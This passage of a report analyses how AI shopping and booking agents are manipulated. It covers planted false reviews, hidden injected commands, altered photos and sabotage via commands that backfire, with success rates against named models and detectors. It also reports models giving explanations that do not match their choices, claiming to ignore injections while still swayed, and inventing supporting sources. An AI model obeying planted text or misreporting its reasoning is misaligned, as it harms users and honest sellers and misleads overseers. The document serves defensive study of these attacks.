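The loss to honest sellers can exceed the loss to users. In the middle case, 15 purchases of $200 go to the wrong seller, so honest sellers lose $3,000 in revenue while users lose $450. At a profit margin of 20%, the honest sellers' lost profit would be $600. If the manipulator's product is just as good, honest sellers still lose $3,000 in revenue even though users lose nothing.

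Under the conditional logit formula, a firm with 300 of every 1,000 sales would lose about 48 of them if a false badge raised a rival's share from 10% to 24.3%. The firm might notice only a slow month, because the badge is on the rival's page and rejected sellers cannot see the agent's reasons.

Sabotage does more harm to particular firms. The false hazard reports in the travel tests usually worked by making the agent rule out the legitimate companies. A company's own denial may not help much. In *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, by the search-marketing company Ahrefs, Gemini, Grok, Perplexity, Copilot and Google's AI Mode all relied on a fake investigation on the blogging site Medium over a brand's official FAQ, and repeated its false details about the founder and location. One model didn't accept the false story, but it never used the official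 pages either. The test concerned facts about a company and didn't measure sales, and Ahrefs sells tools for managing online visibility. Still, a small hotel with few pages about it seems more exposed to such false reports than a chain.

Small sellers can also gain from AI advice. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports a study of 11,573 AI answers in 15 industries, in which 85% of recommendations went to brands outside the industry's top five. But AI models that recommend lesser-known brands can also recommend fake ones. In another study it reports, researchers placed an invented company beside five real ones in simulated search results, and six of nine models recommended it in 94–100% of runs. Only the newest model, Claude Fable 5, consistently left it out, because it could not verify that the company existed. If every agent required a long record of independent coverage, they would stop recommending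 fake companies but would also exclude many new, honest ones.

### Platforms

A booking site that lists manipulated hotels risks losing its users' trust, but its income may not fall straight away. Most sites take a percentage of the price. If a false endorsement lets a seller charge €192 instead of €100 with the same number of sales, a 10% commission rises from €10 to €19.20. Until refunds and complaints come in, the site earns more from the manipulated listing than from the honest one. Commission income alone therefore gives sites little reason to look for manipulation, though this doesn't mean they welcome it.

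Advertising income is also under pressure because agents may avoid sponsored products. In the ACES text list, a "Sponsored" tag cut GPT-4.1's chance of choosing a product from 10% to under 2%. An advertiser who learns this may refuse to pay for the label and may spend the money on planted reviews, which carry no label. Agents that penalize honest disclosure could therefore encourage hidden promotion.

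Agents can also take buyers off the site. In the model by Guo and colleagues, the seller outside the platform has no sales before AI and makes a profit afterwards, and the platform earns no commission on those sales. Even with its best design, the platform can make less profit with AI than without it.

Disputes will probably be hard to settle, because the user approved the payment, the seller delivered a room, and the false sentence the agent read may have come from a third party or disappeared since. Resolving a complaint requires a record of what the agent read at the time. A later section covers the legal question of who is liable.

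### When everyone uses the same model

Suppose 1,000 people are each booking a hotel, and a planted claim has a 10% chance of fooling each of them independently. About 100 will choose badly, and the number is very likely to be between 70 and 130. If they all instead use one model that reads the same page and responds the same way each time, and the claim has a 10% chance of fooling it, there is a 90% chance that nobody chooses badly and a 10% chance that everybody does. The expected number of bad choices is 100 in both cases, but with the shared model, the hotel they would otherwise have chosen has a 10% chance of losing every booking.

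In practice the expected number would rise too, because a seller can test different versions of a page on a personal account, which isn't possible with a crowd of strangers, and publish the one that works. In the SIREN tests, an edit that had once put its target first did so again in about 80% of fresh sessions.

The same concentration affects sellers when nobody is cheating. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues found that, with identical listings, Claude Sonnet 4 bought one Fitbit watch in 45% of trials, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each bought it in about 25%. If shoppers divided evenly between the three models, the watch would have about 32% of sales. If they all moved to Claude Sonnet 4, it would have 45%, and competing watches would lose sales even though their sellers had changed nothing.

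Using several models reduces the risk only to the extent that their mistakes differ. Position bias varied between models in ACES, so a mixture would partly cancel it, but the altered photo of a $50 watch fooled all six models it was tested on. One advantage of a shared model is that its developer can correct an error for every user at once.

### When many sellers manipulate at once

Most experiments let only one seller manipulate. The conditional logit formula gives a rough idea of what happens when the others do too. The table assumes ten equally attractive sellers and a false badge with the same effect as in the price calculation.

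| Sellers with the badge | Share of each seller with it | Share of each seller without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10.0% |
| 1 | 24.3% | 8.4% |
| 5 | 14.9% | 5.1% |
| 9 | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 10.0% | – |

The first seller to cheat more than doubles its sales. The last one to cheat only gets back to its original 10%, but it would have had 3.7% if it had stayed honest. Each seller is better off with the badge whatever the others do, but once all ten have it, their sales are back where they began and they have lost what they spent on it.

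Users are probably harmed most midway through this process. Suppose five of the ten products have a fault that the agent can't see, and their sellers are the first to cheat. These products' combined share rises from 50% to 74%, then falls back to 50% once every product has the badge. By then the agent can no longer learn anything from the badge, so a seller with a genuine award can't use it to stand out. A real agent might start to ignore a badge that every product has, but the formula doesn't account for this.

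*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested honest and dubious ways of rewriting a document so that AI systems favour it. Most did little even when only one author used them, some made the document's ranking worse, and the gains shrank as more authors joined in. Placing the document earlier in the model's input worked much better. These results are reassuring about the average marketing trick, but less so about the planted claims in the later tests, which an attacker chose and revised to be effective.

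Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, models sellers' decisions about whether to attack as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Sellers may hold back for fear of retaliation, especially if they care about future sales. Hu finds that making attacks less likely to succeed can, under some conditions, encourage them. A plausible reason is that retaliation also becomes less likely to succeed, so a seller has less to fear from attacking first. This reasoning holds only if sellers can tell when a rival has attacked, which is doubtful when the evidence is one false sentence on a third-party page. A partial defence is still likely to help in many markets, but its effect on sellers' behaviour needs checking.

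Agents can also give sellers the wrong incentives even when no content is false. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is a simulated market in which customers' agents deal with agents representing businesses. The best models came close to the ideal outcome for customers when search worked perfectly, but did much worse as the number of options grew. All the models tended to accept the first proposal they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better offer. A business in such a market would therefore have reason to spend money on replying faster instead of improving its offer. The models tested are now old, so the size of the bias may have changed.

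### Compared with people who shop for themselves

None of this shows that people would do better without agents. Fake reviews fool people too, and most of the manipulated content described here would be on the page whether an agent or a person read it. If 10 of the 15 users in the middle case would have fallen for the same claim on their own, the agent accounts for only five of the bad choices, or $150 of the $450.

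Agents also have advantages. In the sessions that Wadi and Ma compared with field data, agents inspected more listings than people did and paid less attention to rank. If this wider search saves users an average of $5 a purchase, they gain $5,000 on 1,000 purchases. That is far more than the $450 they lose in the middle case and a little less than the $6,000 they lose in the high one. Some models are also already good at spotting crude fraud. In the test Manic reported, the Claude Opus model never bought the fake deal.

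The people who save money aren't the ones who lose it, though, so a saving of $5 doesn't compensate someone who paid a shop that doesn't exist. Users also see less evidence of manipulation when they ask an agent, because they get a short recommendation instead of the reviews, where they might have noticed five using the same phrase. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, similarly notes that people can manipulate search engines too, but that search engines don't present their results as one definitive answer.

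Few studies compare people and models directly. In the MIT study of edited pictures, the edits influenced both about equally, so an agent seems to judge photographs about as well as a person does. No such comparison exists for the false hazard reports, which had some of the largest effects on models. A researcher could make one cheaply by showing the same ten review pages to a few hundred travellers and counting how many choose the invented company.

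## Protecting the agent's choice

A company that runs an agent can protect the agent's choice before it reads a page, while it reads, when it compares the options and just before it pays. Each defence stops only some kinds of manipulation, and several can hurt honest sellers or the user.

### Limiting what the agent reads

A company can restrict its agent to chosen sites, leave out pages that anyone can edit, or use a more selective search tool. These measures work against commands, false claims and altered pictures, because content that an agent never receives cannot affect it. In Zendel and colleagues' travel-review tests, just switching the search tool could stop nearly all the attacks.

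An agent that skips descriptions and reviews to avoid manipulation loses useful information. The booking site's own fields give a Lyon hotel's price and cancellation terms, but probably only guests will mention that the trams start at five in the morning. The agent will never read an invented vote, but it also can't tell which rooms are quiet. Limiting the agent to a short list of approved sites favours chains, since few travel guides cover a hotel with nine rooms.

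Failure is hard to notice because a planted page on an approved site looks like any other approved page. In most of the SIREN tests, the attacker edited an independent blog or guide, the sort of page a company might well approve. The company can at least log how often its agent reads user-written pages and check whether small businesses have vanished from the agent's recommendations.

### Screening text

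Many companies run outside text through a detector before the agent sees it. Zendel and colleagues ran the text from their travel experiment through two such detectors, an openly available classifier from ProtectAI and the commercial service Lakera Guard.

| Text | Success with no filter | ProtectAI flags | Success behind ProtectAI | Lakera flags | Success behind Lakera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
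| Injected commands | 66.0% | 46% | 35.7% | 84% | 10.6% |
| False safety reviews | 60.4% | 0% | 60.4% | 22% | 47.1% |
| Genuine reviews | – | 0% | – | 8% | – |

The detectors flagged 46–84% of the injected commands but at most 22% of the planted safety reviews. When the detectors filtered the content, the false reviews were therefore 1.7 to 4.4 times as effective as the commands.

Zendel and colleagues calculated the success rates behind the filters by multiplying the success rate with no filter by the share of texts that the detector let through. They did not run the agents again on the filtered pages. An attacker who posts several reviews could do better than the table suggests, because the detector checks each one separately. If Lakera catches each false review with a probability of 22%, independently of the others, it will catch all four only 0.2% of the time (0.22⁴). Even if the reviews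 contain commands, which it catches 84% of the time, at least one of four would get through about half the time (1 − 0.84⁴). The attacker may gain less than these figures suggest, because the detector would probably treat similar reviews alike and one review may persuade less than four.

False alarms are the main drawback. At these rates, on a page with 116 genuine reviews and four fake ones, Lakera would flag about nine genuine reviews and one fake. A site that deleted every flagged review would therefore remove mostly genuine ones.

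A larger model does better, but only against crude manipulation. Jiang and colleagues told GPT-4.1 that one of the eight listings on a page had been altered and asked which one. It identified listings with crude superlatives 97–98% of the time. When the listing was altered with their own method, Cross-Modal Preference Steering, it was right 26% of the time, or 18.5% when the attack changed only the text. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

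Such a detector could discourage sellers from calling everything "the best". But the subtler method had almost the same effect on GPT-4.1 in the shopping test as superlatives in the description, so a seller who switched to it would lose little except time. A shop using a detector also wouldn't know in advance that a page contains an altered listing. If it removed whichever listing GPT-4.1 flagged, it would remove an honest one 74% of the time.

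Some of these misses are understandable. The attack's rules forbade false information, so the altered description could be close to ordinary good copywriting, which a shop has no reason to remove.

A detector's statistics include only what it caught, so they can look good even when it misses most planted claims. To measure the misses, a company has to put known false reviews into a closed copy of its system and count how many reach the agent.

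### Cleaning up pictures

A program can also add random noise to every photograph, blur it or compress it to try to destroy an attacker's pixel changes. Kang and colleagues tested added noise against TRAP, and the attack's success rate stayed at 100% by their lenient definition. TRAP redraws the whole picture, so noise that leaves a hotel room recognisable also leaves its new, more luxurious look.

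Attacks that depend on exact pixel values, such as Seip and Hein's, are more fragile, though an attacker can tune a photo to survive compression. Heavy processing also damages unmanipulated pictures, for instance by making the small print on a medicine box unreadable.

A useful check is to have the agent choose twice, once with the original photos and once with processed copies. If the choice changes, a person can look at the photos. The photos may still be misleading even if the choice stays the same, for example by showing a sofa that the hotel doesn't own.

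### Keeping data apart from commands

Developers also try to make the agent treat web text as information, never as instructions. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes spotlighting, a Microsoft technique that sets untrusted text apart so the model can distinguish it from the user's request. Microsoft's FIDES system also tracks where data came from and limits what the agent may do with it.

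Anthropic combines training with separate safeguards around the model. To test its Chrome extension, Anthropic used an automated attacker that tried and combined many known injection techniques and made 100 attempts in each test environment. The attacker succeeded 8.0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% of the time with improved safeguards.

Newer models resist injections better even without safeguards. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 5 (a developer's account of its tests of a new model) that injections succeeded 3.70% of the time without safeguards when the model used extended thinking, down from 31.5% for Opus 4.8. Without extended thinking, the rate was 4.30%, down from 17.8%. Opus 4.8 therefore followed injected commands more often when it used extended thinking. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate without safeguards, about 1% in both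 settings. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no injections succeeded against Opus 5's browser agent across 129 scenarios, presumably with the safeguards on.

Strict separation can also block legitimate instructions on web pages, such as a hotel's directions for requesting a late check-in, which a user may want the agent to follow. When an agent obeys a stranger's instructions, the failure tends to be easier to spot than when it accepts a false claim, because the agent often does something unrelated to the task, such as opening an email account during a hotel search.

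### Why false facts get through

An agent that treats every word on a hotel's page as data will still use the invented vote, because the user asked for a quiet room. The agent may know that the claim came from a web page, but it cannot tell from that whether the vote took place.

The two kinds of protection can differ widely in the same model. Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed about 1% of injected commands in Anthropic's tests, but SIREN's most successful techniques, most of them claims, worked on it as often as on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The 1% figure therefore doesn't measure how well Sonnet 5 chooses hotels.

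### What developers test

Anthropic's system cards give more detail on prompt injection than most. VentureBeat points out that the Opus 4.8 card reports results separately for each setting, which other developers don't do. In coding, for example, an adaptive attacker succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts without safeguards and 2.09% with them.

These tests measure whether an agent obeys injected commands. The contents list of Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 divides agent safety into malicious use and prompt injection, with separate injection tests for coding, computer use and browsing. The card also has a chapter on bias, but it covers political even-handedness and a question-answering benchmark, not whether an agent favours the first hotel on a page.

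Later cards keep much the same structure. The summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 lists malicious requests, influence campaigns and prompt injection under agent safety. Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in the card, though Anthropic warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions. In Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a review of the November card, the agent safety headings are again influence campaigns and prompt injection.

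None of the agent safety tests named in these lists and summaries measures whether a false claim that contains no command changes what the agent picks. Anthropic may run such tests without publishing them. Until a developer publishes one, a company choosing a model for hotel bookings has to run its own. The Decoder also mentions OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved, but that admission is also about commands.

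Anthropic asked another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, to check a draft of the Opus 5 card's alignment chapter against internal records. Mythos 5 objected that the draft left out how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other agents. Early measurements suggested that Opus 5 can pass on those agents' claims to users without verifying them. In a hotel search, a helper agent might read about the invented vote and report only that travellers voted the hotel the quietest in Lyon. The main agent would then be unable to tell that the hotel was the only source. Anthropic plans to cover multi-agent settings in future.

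### When ignoring a command hurts the brand it names

An injected command may still influence a model's choice when the model refuses to obey it. Paeng (2026), in *The Injection Paradox*, gave models 40 Korean-language documents about wireless earbuds and asked them to rank the products. Four of the documents covered earbuds from Edifier, a less familiar brand. Paeng hid a command to recommend the Edifier earbuds in one of the four, a blog review. The table gives the share of trials in which these earbuds ranked in the top two.

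| Model | No command | Command added | Command and persuasive text added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 17% | 40% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14% | 12% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 8% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 8% | 0% |

Sonnet and Opus did the opposite of what they were commanded to do. The persuasive text can't explain this, because emotional stories and false claims of authority raised Edifier to 70% on Sonnet and 66% on Opus when there was no command. Both models still answered but ranked other brands higher, so a user would have noticed nothing.

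A rival could use this to sabotage Edifier by publishing a blog post about the brand with a hidden command to recommend it. The post could hurt Edifier more than losing a review would. When Paeng replaced the blog review with one of another brand, Opus still put Edifier in the top two in 28% of trials, compared with 8% when the command was present. On Sonnet, both figures were 8%, so the evidence that a command does more harm than a missing review comes mainly from Opus.

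Manipulated content harmed better-known brands less. With the command and the persuasive text together, Apple's earbuds fell from 76% to 42% on Opus. Samsung's fell from 34% to 20%, which could be due to chance with 50 trials in each condition. A small hotel with four web pages about it is probably more vulnerable than a chain with hundreds.

The saboteur also has to know which model the customers use. All four GPT models that Paeng tested moved Edifier up when given a command in a longer document, so the same post could help the rival it was meant to harm. Paeng gave the models all the documents directly, so the tests did not measure how often an agent would find the post. Newer Claude models may also behave differently.

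Asking the model to be fair did not fix the problem. In one version, Opus had to state whether each document contained an injection. It identified the injection in every trial, and in 96% of trials it wrote that it would disregard the injection and judge the products on their merits. But it put Edifier in the top two in only 4% of trials, compared with 72% when it reasoned step by step about clean documents. An agent's statement that it ignored a manipulation is therefore poor evidence that it did.

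Giving the agent clear criteria helped more than warning it about injections. The warning raised the rate at which Opus chose Edifier from 8% to 20%, while an instruction to use noise cancelling, battery life, audio format, water resistance and price raised it to 36%. On Sonnet, the same instruction raised the rate from 8% to 22%, close to the original 26%. This fits the ACES shop results, where a more specific request weakened the effect of badges and positions.

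Cutting the command out before the model sees it would probably work even better, though Paeng didn't test this. The filter should remove only the command. If it discards the whole page, the honest brand loses a review, which was enough to lower Edifier from 54% to 28% on Opus.

### Comparing options in several random orders

Shuffling the options before the agent compares them deals with position bias. A program has to do this, since telling the agent to ignore position had little effect in the ACES shop.

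One shuffle per request is enough to treat sellers fairly. If every user's agent receives eight identical products in a fresh random order, each seller appears equally often in the position the model picks most often, and gets about 12.5% of sales. Shuffling takes almost no computation.

Serving the individual user takes more work. Suppose hotel A is better than hotel B, and the agent picks A 95% of the time when A is listed first but only 45% of the time when it is listed second. If the site always lists B first, 45% of users get the better hotel. Shuffling the order once at random raises this to 70%. If the agent compares the hotels five times, with a new random order each time, and takes the majority choice, it rises to 84%, but the company pays for five comparisons instead of one.

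Voting over repeated comparisons does not protect against a planted claim, because the claim moves with the listing. It can even increase the claim's effect. If the invented vote leads the agent to pick B 70% of the time in any order, taking the majority of five comparisons raises B's share to 84%. Kang and colleagues shuffled their pictures in every trial, and the agent still chose every TRAP picture more often than chance. Shuffling the reviews within a page should also help little, since false reviews in the middle or at the bottom worked nearly as well as those at the top.

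If the winner keeps changing between runs, the options are close for that agent, and it can tell the user so. If the same option keeps winning, something other than position decided the result, but that could still be the planted claim. Shuffling also removes any information in the original order, which matters if the site lists better hotels first.

### Demanding corroboration

To deal with false claims directly, Zendel and colleagues added a corroboration requirement for safety warnings to the agent's instructions. The agent must treat a serious safety claim as unverified if only a small minority of the sources make it, or if the accounts closely resemble one another in wording, timing or story. It may mention an unverified claim, but may not rule out an option because of it unless sources outside the same cluster of stories support the claim.

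They tested the rule on three models, with 50 requests each for jeep tours, taxi drivers and historical tours, which gives 450 answers. The pages and requests were the same with and without the rule.

| Model | Picked the invented company, no rule | With the rule | Ruled out a real company, no rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 64.7% | 0.7% | 83.3% | 0.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.7% | 1.3% | 90.0% | 0.0% |
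| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 88.0% | 8.7% | 99.3% | 11.3% |
| All three | 68.4% | 3.6% | 90.9% | 4.0% |

The attack success rate fell from 68.4% to 3.6% (95% confidence interval 2.2–5.7%), or 16 of 450 answers, 13 of them from Gemini. No other defence against false claims described here worked nearly as well, and this one needs only a few extra sentences of instructions and no retraining.

The models still considered the fake hazard in their reasoning in 98.4% of cases, but the user may never see that reasoning. Under the rule, the agent may mention an unverified warning but doesn't have to. A company that adopts the rule should probably require the agent to pass the warning on, so that the user can decide.

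The attacker in this test did not adapt to the rule. The fake reviews followed templates, so they were the kind of similar accounts that the rule tells the agent to distrust. An attacker who knew the rule could vary the details and post the reviews over several months and on several sites. Zendel and colleagues do not establish whether the rule would work against such an attacker. Luo and Chen's most effective attack put an invented review article in each of the top three search results. They did not test it against a corroboration rule, but it gives some reason for concern, because three pages that agree look like independent support unless the agent can find out who wrote them.

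Review sites are better placed to judge this because they can see when an account was created, what else it has reviewed and which accounts post together. Zendel and colleagues suggest passing such signals to agents. A site could mark each review with the age of the account and whether the guest had a confirmed booking. This would make support harder to fake, and it would not expose anyone's identity.

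The rule also covers only safety claims about providers. It doesn't cover an invented vote or a false official endorsement, and on some models these kinds of text worked better than the hazard text. A company could extend the rule to any claim that decides the choice, but the agent would then have to search more often, and each search could bring in more planted pages. A model can also make up the support, as two did in Luo and Chen's tests, so the rule may seem to have worked when it failed. The agent should therefore have to link to each supporting source, and a program should check that the linked page contains the claim.

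### When a single warning is true

The rule's biggest drawback is that it also holds back true warnings. The first guest to report a broken seat belt or the first diver to report bad air in a tank is a single source. Zendel and colleagues did not test the rule on genuine hazards.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. Let q be the probability that an uncorroborated warning is true, D the user's loss from using a provider that really is dangerous, and c the loss from needlessly switching to the next-best one. The user should switch when

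q × D > (1 − q) × c, or q > c / (c + D)

If switching taxi drivers costs €20 and an accident would cost the equivalent of €20,000, the user should switch whenever a warning about the driver has more than about a 0.1% chance of being true. An agent that rejects a driver after one unverified warning may therefore be acting in the user's interest, even if most such warnings are false.

The calculation assumes that the next-best provider is safe. In the attack, the same reviews that accuse the established companies also recommend the replacement, which may be the most dangerous provider. An agent could avoid the accused companies when the possible harm is severe, but give no weight to the recommendation that came with the accusation. This would make false warnings less useful for promoting a particular company, though a rival could still use them for sabotage. Nobody seems to have tested such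 a rule.

For smaller risks, the original rule seems better. An honest hotel can lose many bookings because of a false rumour about cold breakfasts, while a user who ignores a true one loses very little.

### Asking the user before paying

The last chance to catch a mistake comes before payment. Asking the user to confirm the order stops unwanted purchases, such as the one-click purchase that a browser agent made because of a fake review. It can also stop a payment to the wrong shop if the request names the shop clearly. Muse and Dots already ask before they buy.

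According to Anthropic, an agent that stops to ask about every question loses most of the autonomy that makes it useful, while one that never stops may misread what the user wanted. Anthropic puts Claude in ambiguous situations during training and rewards it for pausing instead of assuming. This should help when a request is unclear, but it is less likely to help with a planted claim, because the claim makes the agent more certain of its choice.

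Confirming every purchase takes users' time. In the middle case of the earlier harm estimate, manipulation changed 15 of 1,000 choices, with an average loss of $30 each. If each confirmation takes 20 seconds, users would spend about five and a half hours confirming all 1,000 choices. Even if they caught every bad choice, that would be about 22 minutes for each one. People who approve many correct purchases are also likely to stop reading the requests.

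When an agent asks for approval, the information it shows the user matters more than how often it asks. A request to approve €150 for hotel B gives the user no basis for questioning the choice. The request would be more useful if it added that hotel A costs the same and that the agent preferred B because of a vote mentioned only on B's own page. The agent could ask this longer question only for purchases where the deciding claim has a single source, or where its choice changed when it shuffled the options.

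A high approval rate doesn't show that approval requests work, because users who read carefully and users who click without looking can both approve nearly everything. A company can tell these users apart by giving volunteers a mock booking in which the agent has chosen a room above a tram line, and counting how many notice.

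## Setting rules for listings written to steer agents

Few people would object if a marketplace banned fake reviews and hidden commands, but it is harder to write a rule against a true sentence that anyone can read, such as the assurance in the agent ad that Davidson and colleagues tested.

No product contains blizyester, so any seller could truthfully say their product is free of it. That claim matters only after a planted web page links the word to harm.

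### How far the sentence moved the models

Davidson and colleagues drew their lists of seven items from 100 real listings in each of four categories, including holiday rentals in Amsterdam. Combining five invented terms, five planted texts and ten sets of listings gave 250 trials for each model and category in each main condition. The researchers counted how often the listing with the assurance reached the top two, which would happen 29% of the time in a random ranking.

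The table gives the average across models when the listing stood in the middle of the list.

| Category | Assurance alone | Planted text in a search result | Planted text in the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty products | 39% | 56% | 100% |
| Job postings | 40% | 50% | 93% |
| Holiday homes | 41% | 46% | 71% |
| Supplements | 23% | 35% | 99% |

The last column is an upper bound, because an attacker who controls only the content cannot write in the user's message. The search results are more realistic, and they had a much smaller effect. For holiday homes, the five-point increase is within the margin of error.

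These averages combine models that responded differently, as mentioned earlier. The planted search result helped the listing mainly with the two Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite behaved more like GPT 5.4 and the Grok models. The models it influenced most were also among the most likely to search for the invented word, so this precaution exposed them to the planted page.

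When the search returned nothing, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked the listing about the same as they had without the assurance, so the planted text caused the effect on these two models. More reasoning made little difference.

The planted texts resembled abstracts of academic papers. The published examples alleged harm and also warned that an item without the assurance might have the problem. An agent that believed this had a reason to give a lower rating to every competing item that lacked the assurance, so a simpler rumour might have less effect. But a real attacker would try to make the texts as persuasive as possible, which the researchers did not do.

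### Why models cannot distrust every new word

When Davidson and colleagues asked the models directly, with only the listing to go on, most called the invented term fake in 62–95% of trials. All but Grok 4.1 Fast called the planted text fake at least 98% of the time. But the models rarely used this ability while ranking. Claude Opus 4.8 pointed out the manipulation most often, but in at most 10% of its explanations after a search. In one case it called the text fabricated and still moved the item up.

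One remedy is to tell agents to ignore terms that seem invented. To test whether this could work, the researchers had models rate how real a set of real and invented terms seemed. They calculated a separation score, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen real term above a randomly chosen invented one. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect separation would score 1.

| When the real terms became public | Separation score across eight models |
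|---|---|
| Decades ago | 0.98–1.00 |
| 2023 | 0.66–0.93 |
| February to September 2026 | 0.56–0.71 |

The newest terms named real ingredients and laws, but they appeared after the models' known training cutoffs, and the models rated them much like the invented ones. Suppose a model has a score of 0.70, and its ratings of real and invented terms follow bell curves of equal width. A filter strict enough to reject 90% of the invented terms would also reject about 70% of the real new ones.

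This also suggests why the models did so well when asked directly. A model that calls everything unfamiliar fake will catch the invented words, but it will also dismiss a genuine noise certificate that Lyon introduced last spring. That would hurt hotels that had just paid for better windows.

### Falsehood, concealment and bypassed judgement

Davidson and colleagues observe that every advertisement tries to steer a decision. Steering an agent therefore can't be an offence in itself, and a rule needs another way to separate manipulation from marketing.

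Falsehood is the easiest criterion to defend. It covers the invented vote in the Lyon example and the false hazard reports in the travel tests. It covers the agent ad only if the marketplace checks pages other than its own, because the attacker needs both a true listing and a false page planted elsewhere.

Some true statements also mislead. A hotel built in 2020 could advertise that it is free of asbestos. Every other new hotel is too, but an agent might mark those hotels down for not mentioning it. EU consumer law already bans one form of this old trick, in which a trader presents rights that every buyer has by law as a special feature of its own offer.

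A rule against content concealed from people works well for hidden commands and for changes to a photo's pixels. It would allow the assurance about blizyester, which is in plain view. It can also catch innocent sellers, because web pages contain a lot of text that most visitors never see, such as image descriptions for blind users. The test should be whether the hidden text differs from what a person would learn from the page.

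The remaining criterion is whether the content bypasses judgement. Davidson and colleagues distinguish content that gives a reader claims to assess from content that exploits how the reader processes information. Their examples of the second kind, from human advertising, are priming, scarcity and the strategic use of colour. This distinction explains why a badge that sways an agent regardless of merit seems wrong. It fits their own attack less well, because the agent checks the unknown word before it decides, and so is using its judgement, but on false evidence.

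The evidence on whether the models were exercising judgement is mixed. About 30% of the explanations that mentioned the invented term and implied a change in rank did not match the actual change. The stated reasoning therefore does not reliably show what influenced the model, and a marketplace could not use it to decide whether a sentence had appealed to the agent's judgement or bypassed it.

None of the three criteria is sufficient alone. Falsehood covers most cases if it applies to everything the seller publishes, on and off the marketplace, and concealment then covers commands and altered pixels. Bypassed judgement is too hard to prove for a marketplace to punish anyone over it, but developers can use it to identify what to fix.

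### The case for calling it ordinary marketing

Hotels have long marketed themselves to travel agents, and websites adapt their pages to search engines. An AI agent is another intermediary, and its user benefits when sellers state their facts in a form the agent can use. A ban on writing for agents would punish the Lyon owner who adds "soundproof windows" because agents look for such details. It could also give developers less reason to fix their models, since they could blame the sellers. On this view, no new rule is needed, because agents that are swayed by empty phrases will lose customers to better agents.

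This is a strong argument against banning optimisation, but it does little to justify the agent ad. Most marketing codes already forbid sellers to invent evidence, whoever the audience is. The market is also slow to penalise agents that are easily misled, because a user who gets a slightly worse hotel seldom finds out.

The comparison with a travel agent also fails because a seller can test a pitch a thousand times on a close copy of an AI agent, which a hotel owner can't do with a human travel agent. Davidson and colleagues see this as a large part of the difference from human advertising, though they consider it a difference of degree. They concede that content tuned to how an agent weighs genuine evidence is hard to classify.

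A sensible rule would therefore let sellers write for agents but restrict how they do it. Testing ten true descriptions and keeping the one that agents choose most often is close to ordinary copywriting. Other sellers may lose some bookings to better wording, as in the ACES tests of rewritten titles, but the user is not misled.

### What 15 marketplaces forbid

Davidson and colleagues surveyed the listing policies of 15 platforms, five in each of three sectors. The table shows how many had each type of rule.

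| Sector | Claims about the offer must be true | No false or denigrating claims about rivals | No manipulation of rankings | No steering of AI readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products (Amazon, eBay, Walmart, Etsy, TikTok Shop) | 5 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Jobs (Indeed, LinkedIn, ZipRecruiter, CareerBuilder, Upwork) | 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Holiday rentals (Airbnb, Vrbo, Expedia, Vacasa, Plum Guide) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

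The rules on rankings come closest to protecting agents, but they target tricks such as hidden text and keyword stuffing. They don't cover a visible, true sentence that sends an agent to another website. None of the five rental platforms had even this type of rule.

Claude Opus 4.8 read and labeled the policies first, and two of the researchers spot-checked its labels. The model may have missed a clause, particularly one in a separate document. The researchers chose the platforms partly because their policies were easy to verify, so the counts may not represent the whole market.

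Davidson and colleagues propose adding a clause on what they call instruction integrity, which would bar sellers from using content "engineered to steer or hijack the agent" that reads the listing. The clause would cover commands, as well as content designed to make an agent fetch and trust outside material that the attacker has anticipated. They accept that a marketplace could not fully enforce the clause, but they think its main value is to establish that the seller is at fault, even if no one catches them.

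### Google's policy on AI answers

Google's search rules already define spam to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) reports that Google made this clarification on May 15, 2026, applying existing rules to AI answers without adding new ones.

Several of these rules fit attacks on AI agents. Google bans cloaking, which means showing a search engine different content from what people see. It also bans text hidden solely to manipulate search engines, but allows hidden text that helps people who use screen readers. Google forbids producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings and not to help users, which would probably cover a network of planted pages about blizyester. A single well-written false page fits the listed categories less clearly, although Google reserves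 the right to act against any spam practice it detects.

Google's policy governs only what appears in Google Search, so it doesn't protect an agent that uses another search engine or reads a hotel's listing on a booking site. The penalties, a lower rank or removal from results, also matter little to someone who can put up a new page the next day. A marketplace has more power over sellers, because a seller who loses an account also loses its reviews and sales history.

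### Writing a rule that sellers can follow

The wording of the proposed clause is too broad for daily use. Almost any good listing is "engineered to steer" its reader, and a seller can't tell in advance which sentences a marketplace would object to. A narrower version could allow sellers to write for AI agents as well as people, but forbid them to:

- include commands addressed to an AI system;
- give an AI system facts that differ from those a person can find on the page;
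- advertise the absence of a substance, fee or practice, unless they can show that it occurs in comparable offers;
- publish or pay for outside pages that make false claims in support of their listing or against a rival's.

The third rule targets the agent ad. It is easier to enforce than the fourth because the marketplace doesn't have to prove who wrote the planted page. A hotel can still advertise "no resort fee", since other hotels charge one. The maker of the blizyester-free jacket would have to show that some jackets contain blizyester, and a web page alone should not be enough. Better evidence would be a regulator's notice, a supplier's data sheet or a laboratory test.

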